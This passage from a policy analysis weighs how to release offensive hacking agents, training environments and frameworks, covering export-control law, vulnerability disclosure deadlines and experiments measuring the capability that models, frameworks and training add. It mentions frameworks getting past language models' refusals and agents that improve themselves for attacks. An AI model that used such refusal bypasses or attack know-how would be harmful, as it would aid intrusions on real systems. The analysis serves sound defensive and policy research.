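| Training environment | No | Unsettled, depends on its parts | Unsettled |
| Trained policy | No | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, even an unpublished exploit is not a listed cybersecurity item. It falls into the residual category, EAR99, and normally needs an export licence only for embargoed countries or for certain buyers and uses. However, a note explaining how to develop the exploit could be listed technology, and the laboratory would then need a licence to send it to this company. An exploit made for military use may fall under the stricter rules for weapons.

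The command tool delivers exploits to target machines and then controls those machines, so it is listed if its makers specially designed it for that purpose. ACE does not cover an ordinary sale to a private company in China, but a similar company in Japan could receive the tool without a licence. If the tool encrypts its traffic, the laboratory has to follow the encryption rules instead, which may change whether it needs a licence.

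Once the laboratory posts the tool on a public website, the Chinese company can download it. The laboratory needs no licence, as long as any encryption code meets the extra conditions.

An abstract training simulator in the style of NASim runs no attack code, so it does not itself generate, command or deliver intrusion software. A cyber range full of flawed programs is probably also outside that entry since the 2017 change, because the programs are only targets. But a range may include a purpose-built system for launching attacks, which could be listed as a command tool.

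The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) also lists software specially designed for the "development" of a controlled tool. If the laboratory built its environment to train an attacking agent, and that agent counts as a controlled tool, the environment might be controlled as well. The laboratory could reply that it also uses the environment to train defenders. The bureau wrote its guidance for conventional software and did not specify whether training an agent counts as "development."

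Lawyers would first have to decide how to classify a trained policy, which is a file of numbers called weights. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein also thinks that weights fit export law better than a model's answers do. Mayer Brown notes that the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule did not specify whether a model itself was technology. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI models in mind.

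Even if a policy counts as technology, it is listed only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using a listed item. A policy trained to pick actions in an abstract simulator has little connection to any real attack tool, while one trained on a cyber range to operate the laboratory's own command tool has a much closer connection. Packaging that policy with the command tool would probably make the whole package a listed tool.

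Under BIS's guidance, a program that meets the definition of intrusion software counts as intrusion software, and so is not listed, even if it also commands or delivers other intrusion software. BIS was discussing code that an attacker delivers to a target machine. Read literally, the guidance could exempt an agent that hides on a victim's computer and attacks others from there, while a tool that does similar work from the operator's own computer stays on the list. BIS would probably reject that reading.

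A general-purpose language model probably falls outside the software entry, even if it writes excellent exploits, because its makers did not specially design it to generate intrusion software. This may help explain why the Commerce Department used an individual letter against Anthropic instead of the existing list. A developer who retrains such a model for hacking has a weaker argument that it falls outside the entry, which also covers software "modified" for that purpose.

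### Whether the controls worked

There is little evidence that the controls reduced spyware sales. Hinck wrote in early 2018 that reports kept emerging of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators, although intrusion software had been on the EU's control list since 2015. In 2022 the European Parliament set up a committee to investigate EU governments' own use of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Export controls don't restrict what a government buys from companies in its own country, and they do little to limit sales that the exporting government approves.

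France and Britain, which had proposed the original controls, launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024, a sign that those controls had not solved the problem. Bromley and Brockmann note that the process's 2025 code of practice for states is voluntary.

Sales might still have been higher without the controls. SIPRI (2025) tabulates the licences that EU states granted and refused for spyware and similar tools between 2015 and 2022. Such records help hold governments to account, which Anderson and the groups considered a benefit of export controls even when officials block nothing. But a refusal does not show that the buyer failed to get a tool, since another company may have sold it one. The records also do not show which sellers never applied or which moved to a more lenient country.

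Enforcement is also difficult. According to SIPRI, governments need skills such as digital forensics to police transfers of software and knowledge, and smaller states may lack them. Available guidance on assessing exports does not explicitly cover the human rights risks of spyware, even though those risks were the reason for the controls. SIPRI sees only a limited role for the Wassenaar Arrangement in developing new controls in the current international climate.

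There is also little evidence that the rules harmed research. Most of the alarming predictions were about the 2015 American draft, which never took effect. The drop from almost 300 comments to 12 suggests that the later rules worried far fewer people, though some researchers may have stopped following the dispute after six years.

In 2021 BIS estimated that its new rules would lead to 170 additional licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, the paperwork would cost about $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered BIS a better figure. The estimate covers only the time spent on application forms, not legal advice, delays, or the time researchers spend finding out whether they need a licence.

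It also leaves out work that people abandon. One company told BIS that it would have to check foreign researchers and "bug bounty" hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, for government ties before communicating with them, and that this would discourage cross-border work. BIS agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement to stop governments of concern from obtaining the tools through intermediaries.

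## How far vulnerability disclosure norms apply

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually report it privately, give the owner time to repair it, and then publish the details. American export rules make an exception for such reports, and AgentCyberRange and MobileCybench followed the practice for new flaws in their environments. The practice does not transfer directly to releasing hacking agents, because researchers developed it for single flaws that an owner can repair, and a hacking agent works on many flaws in many owners' software.

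### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Under secrecy, the finder of a flaw tells nobody, or only the software's maker, and neither publishes it. Supporters argue that publication arms criminals who would never have found the flaw themselves. The strength of that argument depends on how likely someone else is to find it. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. A RAND Corporation study of about 200 secretly held exploits put the figure at 5.7 per cent. Secrecy also gives the maker little reason to fix the flaw quickly, and customers who don't know about it cannot protect themselves.

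Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw immediately, sometimes with a working exploit. Its supporters think criminals may already know about the flaw. They want users to be able to switch off the affected software, and they count on embarrassment to push the vendor to act. In 2000 the security company SecurityFocus often posted exploits while it was still trying to reach the vendor, according to Government Technology.

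Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may harm the public. But it also warns that without a responsible channel, frustrated finders often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act.

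### How long finders wait

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It can move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if fixing it requires changing a technical standard.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day deadline for vendors to fix the flaws it reports. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install a patch before it published the details. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire (Willis, 2025).

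In November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days and most of its special cases. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026).

For flaws that a vendor fixes 20, 47 or 83 days after they are reported, the table shows how many days users have under each of these rules to install the fix before the details are published. A negative number means the details are published before the fix.

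| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 47 | Fixed on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 days (2021 to November 2026) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Project Zero, 90 days (now) | 70 | 43 | 7 |
| Project Zero, 60 days (from February 2027) | 40 | 13 | −23 |
| CERT/CC, 45 days | 25 | −2 | −38 |
| Project Zero, 30 days (from January 2028) | 10 | −17 | −53 |

ISO/IEC 29147, a voluntary standard for vendors, describes how they should receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories. It sets no deadline for repairs, so a vendor can follow it and still take a year to fix a flaw.

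### Laws that require reports to the state

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the steps. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team, which passes them to ENISA and to the equivalent teams in other countries where the product is on sale. The national team can delay sharing in exceptional cases. The duty also covers products that the manufacturer no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

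The Act does little about hacking agents. If criminals use a published framework to break into a hospital through a flaw in its database, the database's maker has to report the attack, but the framework's makers don't, because nobody exploited a flaw in their product.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, require a company to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. Those who find flaws generally may not publish them before the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division after one of the division's engineers reported a severe flaw in the logging program Log4j to its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

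Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to China's intelligence service. A state that learns of a flaw before users can repair it can use the flaw for spying. The EU's narrower duty reduces this risk because manufacturers have to report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about.

The Chinese rules also forbid publishing or supplying programs made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. This test is close to the Budapest Convention's and leaves similar uncertainty about dual-use tools.

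### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, they estimated that a vendor who had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw became public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source vendors.

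Suppose a vendor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret. The chance of a patch within 45 days is then 36 per cent. If publishing the flaw raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, the 45-day chance rises to 68 per cent.

The study is observational, and flaws do not become public at random. The ones that leak early may be easier to find and repair. The study also measured when vendors released patches, not when customers installed them. Faster patches could still leave people worse off if publication brings more attacks.

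In 2008, Arora, Telang and Hao Xu gave a theoretical reason for deadlines. A vendor bears only part of the losses when its customers are attacked, so left alone it will patch later than is best for everyone, and a deadline can correct this delay.

Project Zero's experience fits the theory. By the start of 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. There is no comparison group, and most of these vendors were large companies with paid security teams. The evidence therefore applies mainly to organisations that could repair their software faster but needed a reason to, and only weakly to a volunteer with 50 new reports and a full-time job.

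### What happens when machines find the flaws

That volunteer's problem is now common. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its own count (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days, it reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

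Part of this gap exists because patches take time and the newest reports are only days old. The reports also vary in quality. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, so lack of awareness does not explain most of the backlog. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to a company statement quoted by longform.social.

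AI also weakens the case for waiting. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that assuming zero days between patch and exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". Her team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and others can find the same flaws with their own models. For example, the security company VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

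Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines for the same reason. From 1 January 2027, it will wait 30 days before publishing severe flaws and 45 days before publishing others, instead of 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It agrees a pace with maintainers before sending large batches and includes a candidate patch where it can. Under the old policy, it left some severe flaws unpublished after 90 days, which suggests that the shorter deadlines will be hard to keep.

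Anthropic and Project Zero disagree on two points. Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, but Silvanovich thinks such a delay creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic also sets its deadlines by severity, while Silvanovich says severity has no effect on whether attackers will find a flaw. She is probably right about skilled attackers with good models, but a delay can still help against less capable attackers, and sorting by severity at least helps an overloaded maintainer decide where to start.

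Others in the field worry more about the disclosure process than its timing. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, says that AI's speed cannot override the need for human trust. The US government has set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of flaws found by AI. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the promises made for the programme overblown, but said it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

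A case in October showed the benefits and limits of coordinated disclosure. In August the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work with PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare to prepare protections. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, the secrecy almost held until the patches were ready, but the process broke down at the end. Many sites went offline as a precaution.

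OpenAI then proposed a general procedure for flaws of this size. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others get early notice.
3. Governments join.
4. More distributors and operators learn of the flaw.
5. The patch comes out, with help for those installing it.

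Maintainers decide which organisations learn of a vulnerability early, based on each one's protective role, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh that risk against the value of early warning.

### Environments with old flaws and new ones

Coordinated disclosure works because there is one flaw, an owner who can fix it, and a date after which publication does little harm. Some training environments nearly meet these conditions.

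BountyBench, one of the benchmarks that ARTEMIS's makers cited as a precedent, contains 40 flaws from 25 real software systems, with a patch for each. Companies had already offered rewards for these flaws, and the systems' owners have long known about them, so nobody is left to notify. People who run old versions are still exposed, but they were exposed before the benchmark appeared. Disclosure norms therefore allowed the benchmark's makers to publish the flaws.

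AgentCyberRange is a harder case because it did not always wait for a fix before including a zero-day. If one of its 15 web applications still had an unpatched flaw on release day, CERT/CC's rule would require holding back that application until 45 days after the flaw was reported and publishing the other 14 at once. Removing only the answer key would not be enough, because attackers could infer from the application's inclusion that it contains a flaw worth looking for. MobileCybench's staged release already works in much this way.

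The disclosure norm therefore works for individual flaws in an environment, but it does not cover what an agent learns there. Once every flaw in AgentCyberRange has a patch, the norm gives no further reason to withhold anything. People can still use the range to train an agent that breaks into other software, because a patched flaw is just as useful as an exercise.

### Frameworks and trained agents

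Even the first step of coordinated disclosure is difficult with a framework such as Cochise. CERT/CC's *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a finder who keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". A framework's author could tell every organisation with a network and still not reach that point, because the framework will also work on flaws that programmers have not yet written.

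CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that finders who cannot reach a vendor can ask a coordinator for help or publish on their own, since publicity often makes a silent vendor easier to reach. Applied literally, this advice would allow anyone who builds a hacking agent to publish it at once. But the guide justifies publication as a way to put pressure on an owner, and no single owner can respond to the release of a hacking agent.

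Publishing a tool can press many system owners to fix a weakness at once. In 2010 Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on a public wireless network take over other people's accounts on popular websites. The weakness and its remedy, encrypting the whole visit instead of only the login, were both well known. Facebook offered this encryption to its users three months later. Firesheep worked as disclosure because it demonstrated one weakness with one known repair. An agent that tries hundreds of different attacks shows owners that they need better security in general, but doesn't point to a specific repair.

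Disclosure norms can apply to one part of a framework, the way it gets past models' refusals, because the companies that run the models can act on a report. The makers of ARTEMIS could have told those companies how it gets past refusals, waited 30 or 45 days for better safeguards, and then published. Such a deadline seems realistic, since Anthropic took less than three weeks to fix the bypass that Amazon found. Reporting would not help with open-weight models.

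A team could also give security companies an early copy of the framework so that they can learn to recognise its typical behaviour. This step is adapted from the second stage of OpenAI's procedure. The benefit would be modest because an attacker can change readable code, but the step would delay the release by only a few weeks.

Deciding how long a head start to give defenders is harder with a trained agent than with a single flaw. The finder of a flaw can check whether a patch exists, but defenders facing an agent would have to find and repair everything it can exploit while they keep installing new software. A fixed delay of 90 days would still let them repair some flaws before criminals got the agent, but no event would show that the danger had passed.

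### A weakness that no single patch can fix

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This disclosure problem also had no single owner. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software company can patch them. Organisations have to replace the affected methods, which can take a large organisation years.

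The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected methods, their own techniques or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

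Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication let cryptographers study the results at little risk.

Withholding the methods makes sense in December's case because defenders don't need them. Replacement standards already exist, and an organisation can adopt them without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. A similar warning about a hacking agent would be much less useful, because an organisation can't repair its systems until it knows which ones the agent can enter. That is a reason to give defenders the agent, or at least its results, and not just a warning.

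Telling one government first puts other countries at risk. American agencies spy on foreign networks as well as protecting their own, and a government that knows the weaknesses may be able to attack other countries until they move to the new standards. A foreign ministry that relies on the affected cryptography has reason to worry whether the company chose to report, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, or was legally required to, as a Chinese company would have been.

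Outsiders also have to take most of the statement on trust. For ordinary flaws, Anthropic already partly addresses this problem by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report that reveals nothing about its contents. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text since. Its public list had 7,349 such entries in early November. The joint statement includes no hashes. Research teams that withhold exploits or logs from hacking agents could easily adopt the method, although a hash does not prove that a record is correct.

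## How much capability comes from the environment, the framework and the model

Release rules should be strictest for the components that add most to an attacker's abilities. Happe and Cito think most of the ability comes from the language model, which is one of their reasons for publishing a small framework. Other researchers worry more about environments, because agents can practise in them. Changing one component while keeping the others the same can test these views. Several teams have done this since 2025, though only on practice targets.

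### The same test with different models

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine language models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Every model got the same tools, a short description of each flaw, and the repair that had fixed it. Each model had three tries per flaw, with up to 300 turns per try. Lee and Brumley recorded how far each model got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice, which is what a real attacker would want.

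Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use at the time, fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. The other eight models, all publicly available, fully exploited none. The tools and tasks were identical, so the difference came from the models. More turns would probably not have closed the gap, because the weaker models often stopped progressing well before the turn limit. Companies have since released stronger public models, so the size of the gap matters more than the scores.

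The exact size of the gap is uncertain. A later talk by Brumley, *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026), gave much higher figures than the paper, with 30 flaws for Mythos Preview and about 28 (68 per cent) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The write-up of the talk does not explain the change. The paper is better evidence because it documents its methods. But if GPT-5.5 did go from 0 flaws to about 28, something other than the choice of model, perhaps the number of tries or the framework, made a very large difference.

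Dhakal and colleagues found that the model had a smaller but still large effect on performance against their 104 deliberately flawed web applications. They ran three general coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, and compared the results with the published scores of two specialised hacking frameworks, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2.

| Model | Framework | Tasks solved in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Pi | 50.0% |
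| GPT-5 | OpenCode | 53.4% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | MAPTA (specialised) | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2 (specialised) | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 92.3% |

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 while keeping Codex as the framework raised the score by 25 percentage points. The figures for the coding assistants are averages of two passes.

GPT-5.5 also had a bigger budget, up to $5 per task instead of $0.75, but that does not explain most of the improvement. It solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, while GPT-5 solved 81 in its two passes combined. Memorization is harder to rule out, since a newer model is more likely to have seen the public tasks during training.

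These results support Happe and Cito's view and show how much a published framework can improve when its user switches to a newer model.

### The same model in different frameworks

The two specialised frameworks in the table scored 9.6 and 5.2 points higher than Codex did with the same or a closely matched model. Some of that difference may come from the set-up, because Dhakal and colleagues did not run either framework themselves and had to repair about 40 of the test applications. The three general assistants differed by up to 17 points, so in this test choosing a good one mattered more than adding hacking features.

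Adding written security advice to Codex's instructions lowered its average score with GPT-5 from 67.3 per cent to 58.7 or 61.5 per cent, depending on the version of the advice.

An attacker can also make up for a plain framework by trying again. Two passes of Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 different tasks, one more than MAPTA solved in a single pass. The two Codex passes cost about $55 and the MAPTA pass cost about $21, so MAPTA's specialised framework mainly saved money.

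Lee and Brumley found a similar saving. When they replaced their own simple framework with Codex, GPT-5.5 completed an attack on one flaw instead of none, and the average cost per try fell from $51 to $10. They also tried interrupting the models with advice, such as reminders to submit unfinished work. With this advice, GPT-5.5 reached the middle stages of an attack on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached them on only 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended early through technical failures. A framework adjusted for one model may therefore help another less.

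Happe and Cito tested how far a strong model could get with very little framework. They ran Cochise on a practice network of Windows machines divided into three domains (groups of computers and accounts administered together). The agent started with control of one machine inside the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. They ran it five times each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

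Each model took over all three domains in three of its five runs, and at least one domain in every run. Opus took over about 38 accounts an hour to Gemini's 16, but each account cost $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini. Five runs are too few to say which model is more reliable, because three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Happe and Cito compare the network to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized business. They conclude that targets this easy leave little room to measure further progress. The easy targets also make the test less informative about frameworks, because a framework's extra features may matter only on a harder network.

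The framework may also have contributed to the result. In earlier trials on the same network, Happe and Cito used mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler framework for general programming, which made a first break-in but did not get much further. Cochise adds a planner that tracks the whole attack while short-lived helpers carry out single tasks, and this may have made the difference. Happe and Cito caution that they observed only one pairing of framework and model at one point in time, and expect stronger models to need less help from the framework.

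Weaker models may benefit more from frameworks than stronger ones do. Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which frameworks that simplify the available actions improved smaller models' results on networks of several machines. That possibility somewhat weakens their argument for open release, because a framework that adds five points to GPT-5.2 might add much more to a small open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

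Getting past refusals, as ARTEMIS did, is another exception, because the choice of framework then determines whether there is an attack at all.

Holding back an ordinary framework achieves little when free coding assistants come within ten points of it. Before publishing a new framework, its makers could compare it with a plain assistant using the same model, then repeat the test with a small open-weight model and with a model that normally refuses hacking requests. A large gain in either of the last two tests would be a good reason to hold back the part of the framework that produced it.

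### What training in an environment adds

Most tests of hacking agents measure an agent as its makers left it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve one without outside help, with eight hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The computing cost less than $36. They used an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on 36 tasks from a hacking contest for high school students.

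The unimproved agent solved 58 per cent of the tasks on a single try. In the best method, the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure and tried again. This raised performance by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline, which would take it above 81 per cent. Wei and colleagues also tested repeating attempts unchanged, allowing longer attempts, retraining the model on its own successes, and having it redesign its framework.

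Part of the gain comes from allowing more than one try. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would therefore have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries, without having learned anything. Rewriting the instructions worked better than plain repetition, so the agent in the experiment made some use of its failures.

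An attacker can retry without limit only if the target returns to its starting condition after each attempt. A file on the attacker's own computer works this way, but a company's login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of the two situations separately. When the target doesn't reset, attackers have to do most of their improving beforehand, on something else.

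A published environment gives attackers somewhere to practise. Wei and colleagues had the model attempt 54 practice tasks, then retrained it on the logs of its 33 successes. The retrained model did better on the 36 test tasks, which it had not practised on. However, retraining took more computing per unit of improvement than retrying did. The 40 per cent figure therefore overstates what an attacker with $36 would gain from practising in a published environment before attacking a real network.

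The budget still matters for policy because almost any criminal can afford $36. A publisher who tests an agent only as released will therefore underestimate what it can do. Wei and colleagues suggest that testers at least increase the number and length of tries until the results level off.

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, measured the effect of training more directly. They used an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. They trained it on more than 500 walkthroughs, in which people explain how they solved hacking exercises, and then let it practise in InterCode CTF, the public benchmark from which Wei and colleagues also drew their tasks. They tested it on two other benchmarks, with three tries at each task. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

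| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Copying the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| Practice in the environment | 3 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs, then practice | 8 | 6 |

Practice alone added two tasks on AutoPenBench and one on Cybench. When it came after the walkthroughs, it added five on AutoPenBench and one on Cybench. These gains are small enough that a few lucky runs could change them. But the model practised on one set of public tasks and improved on two others, which supports the concern that a benchmark can also be used for training.

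The fully trained model solved one more AutoPenBench task than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and one fewer than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker in 2025 could have got similar results by using a commercial model. The main advantage of training a small model was that no provider could refuse the attacker's requests or close their account. These results suggest that publishing an environment most helps attackers who cannot or dare not use a commercial service but know how to train a model.

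Companies train models on far more environments than the 658 challenges in the public CTF-Dojo collection. In May 2026 the security company Bugcrowd (2026) began selling access to what it describes as hundreds of thousands of training environments, built from real flaws in open-source software. It said leading developers of language models were already using them. Brumley, the company's chief AI scientist and a Carnegie Mellon professor, said it supplied some partners with up to 10,000 environments a month.

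Neither Bugcrowd's announcement nor Brumley's talk gives a model's results before and after this training, and Brumley does not claim full credit for the models' progress. The commercial supply still affects the case for restricting public environments, because a large AI company that can buy thousands of environments a month gains little from a university's 15 flawed applications. Those applications are more useful to a university group or a small criminal team, which probably can't buy commercial environments.

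Good environments also need reliable scoring, which is hard to build. Brumley says half of the hand-made challenges in an earlier DARPA contest contained flaws their designers did not know about. If the scoring program accepts only the expected flaw, it will mark the discovery of another real flaw as a failure. If it rewards every crash equally, the agent can collect points by finding the easiest flaw repeatedly. Bugcrowd's system counts distinct flaws and adds confirmed new ones to its answer key.

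Bugcrowd says that customers can start training in weeks instead of spending years building their own environments. That is a sales claim, but downloading a well-made environment does save the time and expertise needed to build one, a benefit that success rates don't measure. A team that wanted to limit this benefit could publish its flawed applications but keep the scoring program on its own server and cap the number of attempts. Other researchers could still compare agents, but training one over many thousands of attempts would be harder.

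The commercial environments also complicate the comparison between models. Lee and Brumley's results for Mythos Preview reflect all the training Anthropic gave it, which may have included practice on hacking tasks. Their test cannot separate the effect of that practice from the model's general ability. So even if nearly all of an agent's capability is in the model when someone uses it, some of that capability may have come from training environments.

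### From simulated networks to real ones

Simulators such as NASim and CybORG carry much less risk, because agents trained in them often fail when the network changes. Developers use simulators for speed. An agent may need a million actions to learn a good policy, which would take 23 days on real machines at two seconds per action, not counting the time to reset the machines between attempts.

Two common shortcuts in older simulators make this worse. Many use the same network in every attempt, which the agent can memorise. Many also show the agent the whole network from the start, so it never has to learn to gather information. Either way, the agent can score perfectly in training without learning anything useful elsewhere, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting.

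*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) removes both shortcuts from NASim. Its version generates a new network of five to eight machines for every attempt and shows the agent only the result of its latest action, so when the agent scans a second machine, it can no longer see the result from the first. A zero in the agent's data can mean either that a program is absent or that the agent has not looked for it yet.

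An agent in this situation needs some form of memory. Simon, Libin and Mees compared several, including two complex types of neural network. The best was a simple running table of everything the agent had discovered, like a human tester's notes. With it, the agent learned a good policy in about 1 million steps, while the other methods took 2 to 4 million. An agent without memory still finished its attacks but needed many more actions.

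These agents can cope with networks they have not seen, but the networks are very simple. Each machine runs one of two operating systems, and the networks have only two kinds of vulnerable service and two kinds of vulnerable process. Scans always succeed when the agent has the necessary access, and exploits work 90 per cent of the time. Janisch and colleagues call the difference between such a simulation and a real system the "reality gap". They built their emulator so that researchers could check whether skills learned in simulation still work on virtual machines.

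A trained agent can fail when only the network addresses change. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) used NetSecGame to train agents on five versions of a simulated company network that differed only in the machines' addresses, then tested them on a sixth version with new addresses. One agent won every game on the five training versions and none on the sixth, because its software treated the same situation with different addresses as almost entirely new.

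Hiding the addresses did not fully solve the problem. Another type of agent, which did not see them, still won 28 percentage points fewer games on the new version than agents of the same type that played on the version they had trained on. An agent that classified machines by their role in the network handled the change much better.

A language-model agent did best on the new version. It used GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and won 250 of 263 games (95.1 per cent) without any training in NetSecGame. Almost all its losses came from repeatedly proposing moves the game did not allow. It was much more expensive to run than the small trained agents because it called a large model before every move.

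Defensive agents show a similar pattern. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that a language model specialised in cybersecurity, given carefully written instructions, defended CybORG's simulated network better than agents trained in that environment. The researchers then tried seven ways of teaching a small agent from the language model and letting it improve further on its own. None of the small agents consistently beat the language model.

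An attacker with access to a decent language model has little reason to download a policy trained in an abstract simulator, so publishing such policies seems safe. CybORG's agents often succeeded on virtual machines, but only on the small network they had trained on. A policy trained on many varied, realistic networks would be riskier, because that variety helps skills carry over to new networks.

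### What the experiments leave out

None of these papers measures how much a real attacker gains from a published environment. In all of them, researchers run the agents against practice systems. A criminal has to choose a victim, avoid detection and make money from the break-in, and extra skill at contest tasks may not help much with any of that. Studies of real intrusions can show which tools attackers used, but not how well the same attackers would have done without them.

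A controlled trial could better estimate how much a published environment helps attackers. Researchers could give two groups of moderately skilled volunteers the same language model, budget and time, but let only one group use the environment. Both groups would then attack a defended cyber range that neither had seen. The difference between their success rates would be the estimate. The control group should be free to use everything already on the internet, since attackers are. Otherwise the trial would measure the value of having any practice material, rather than what this release adds.

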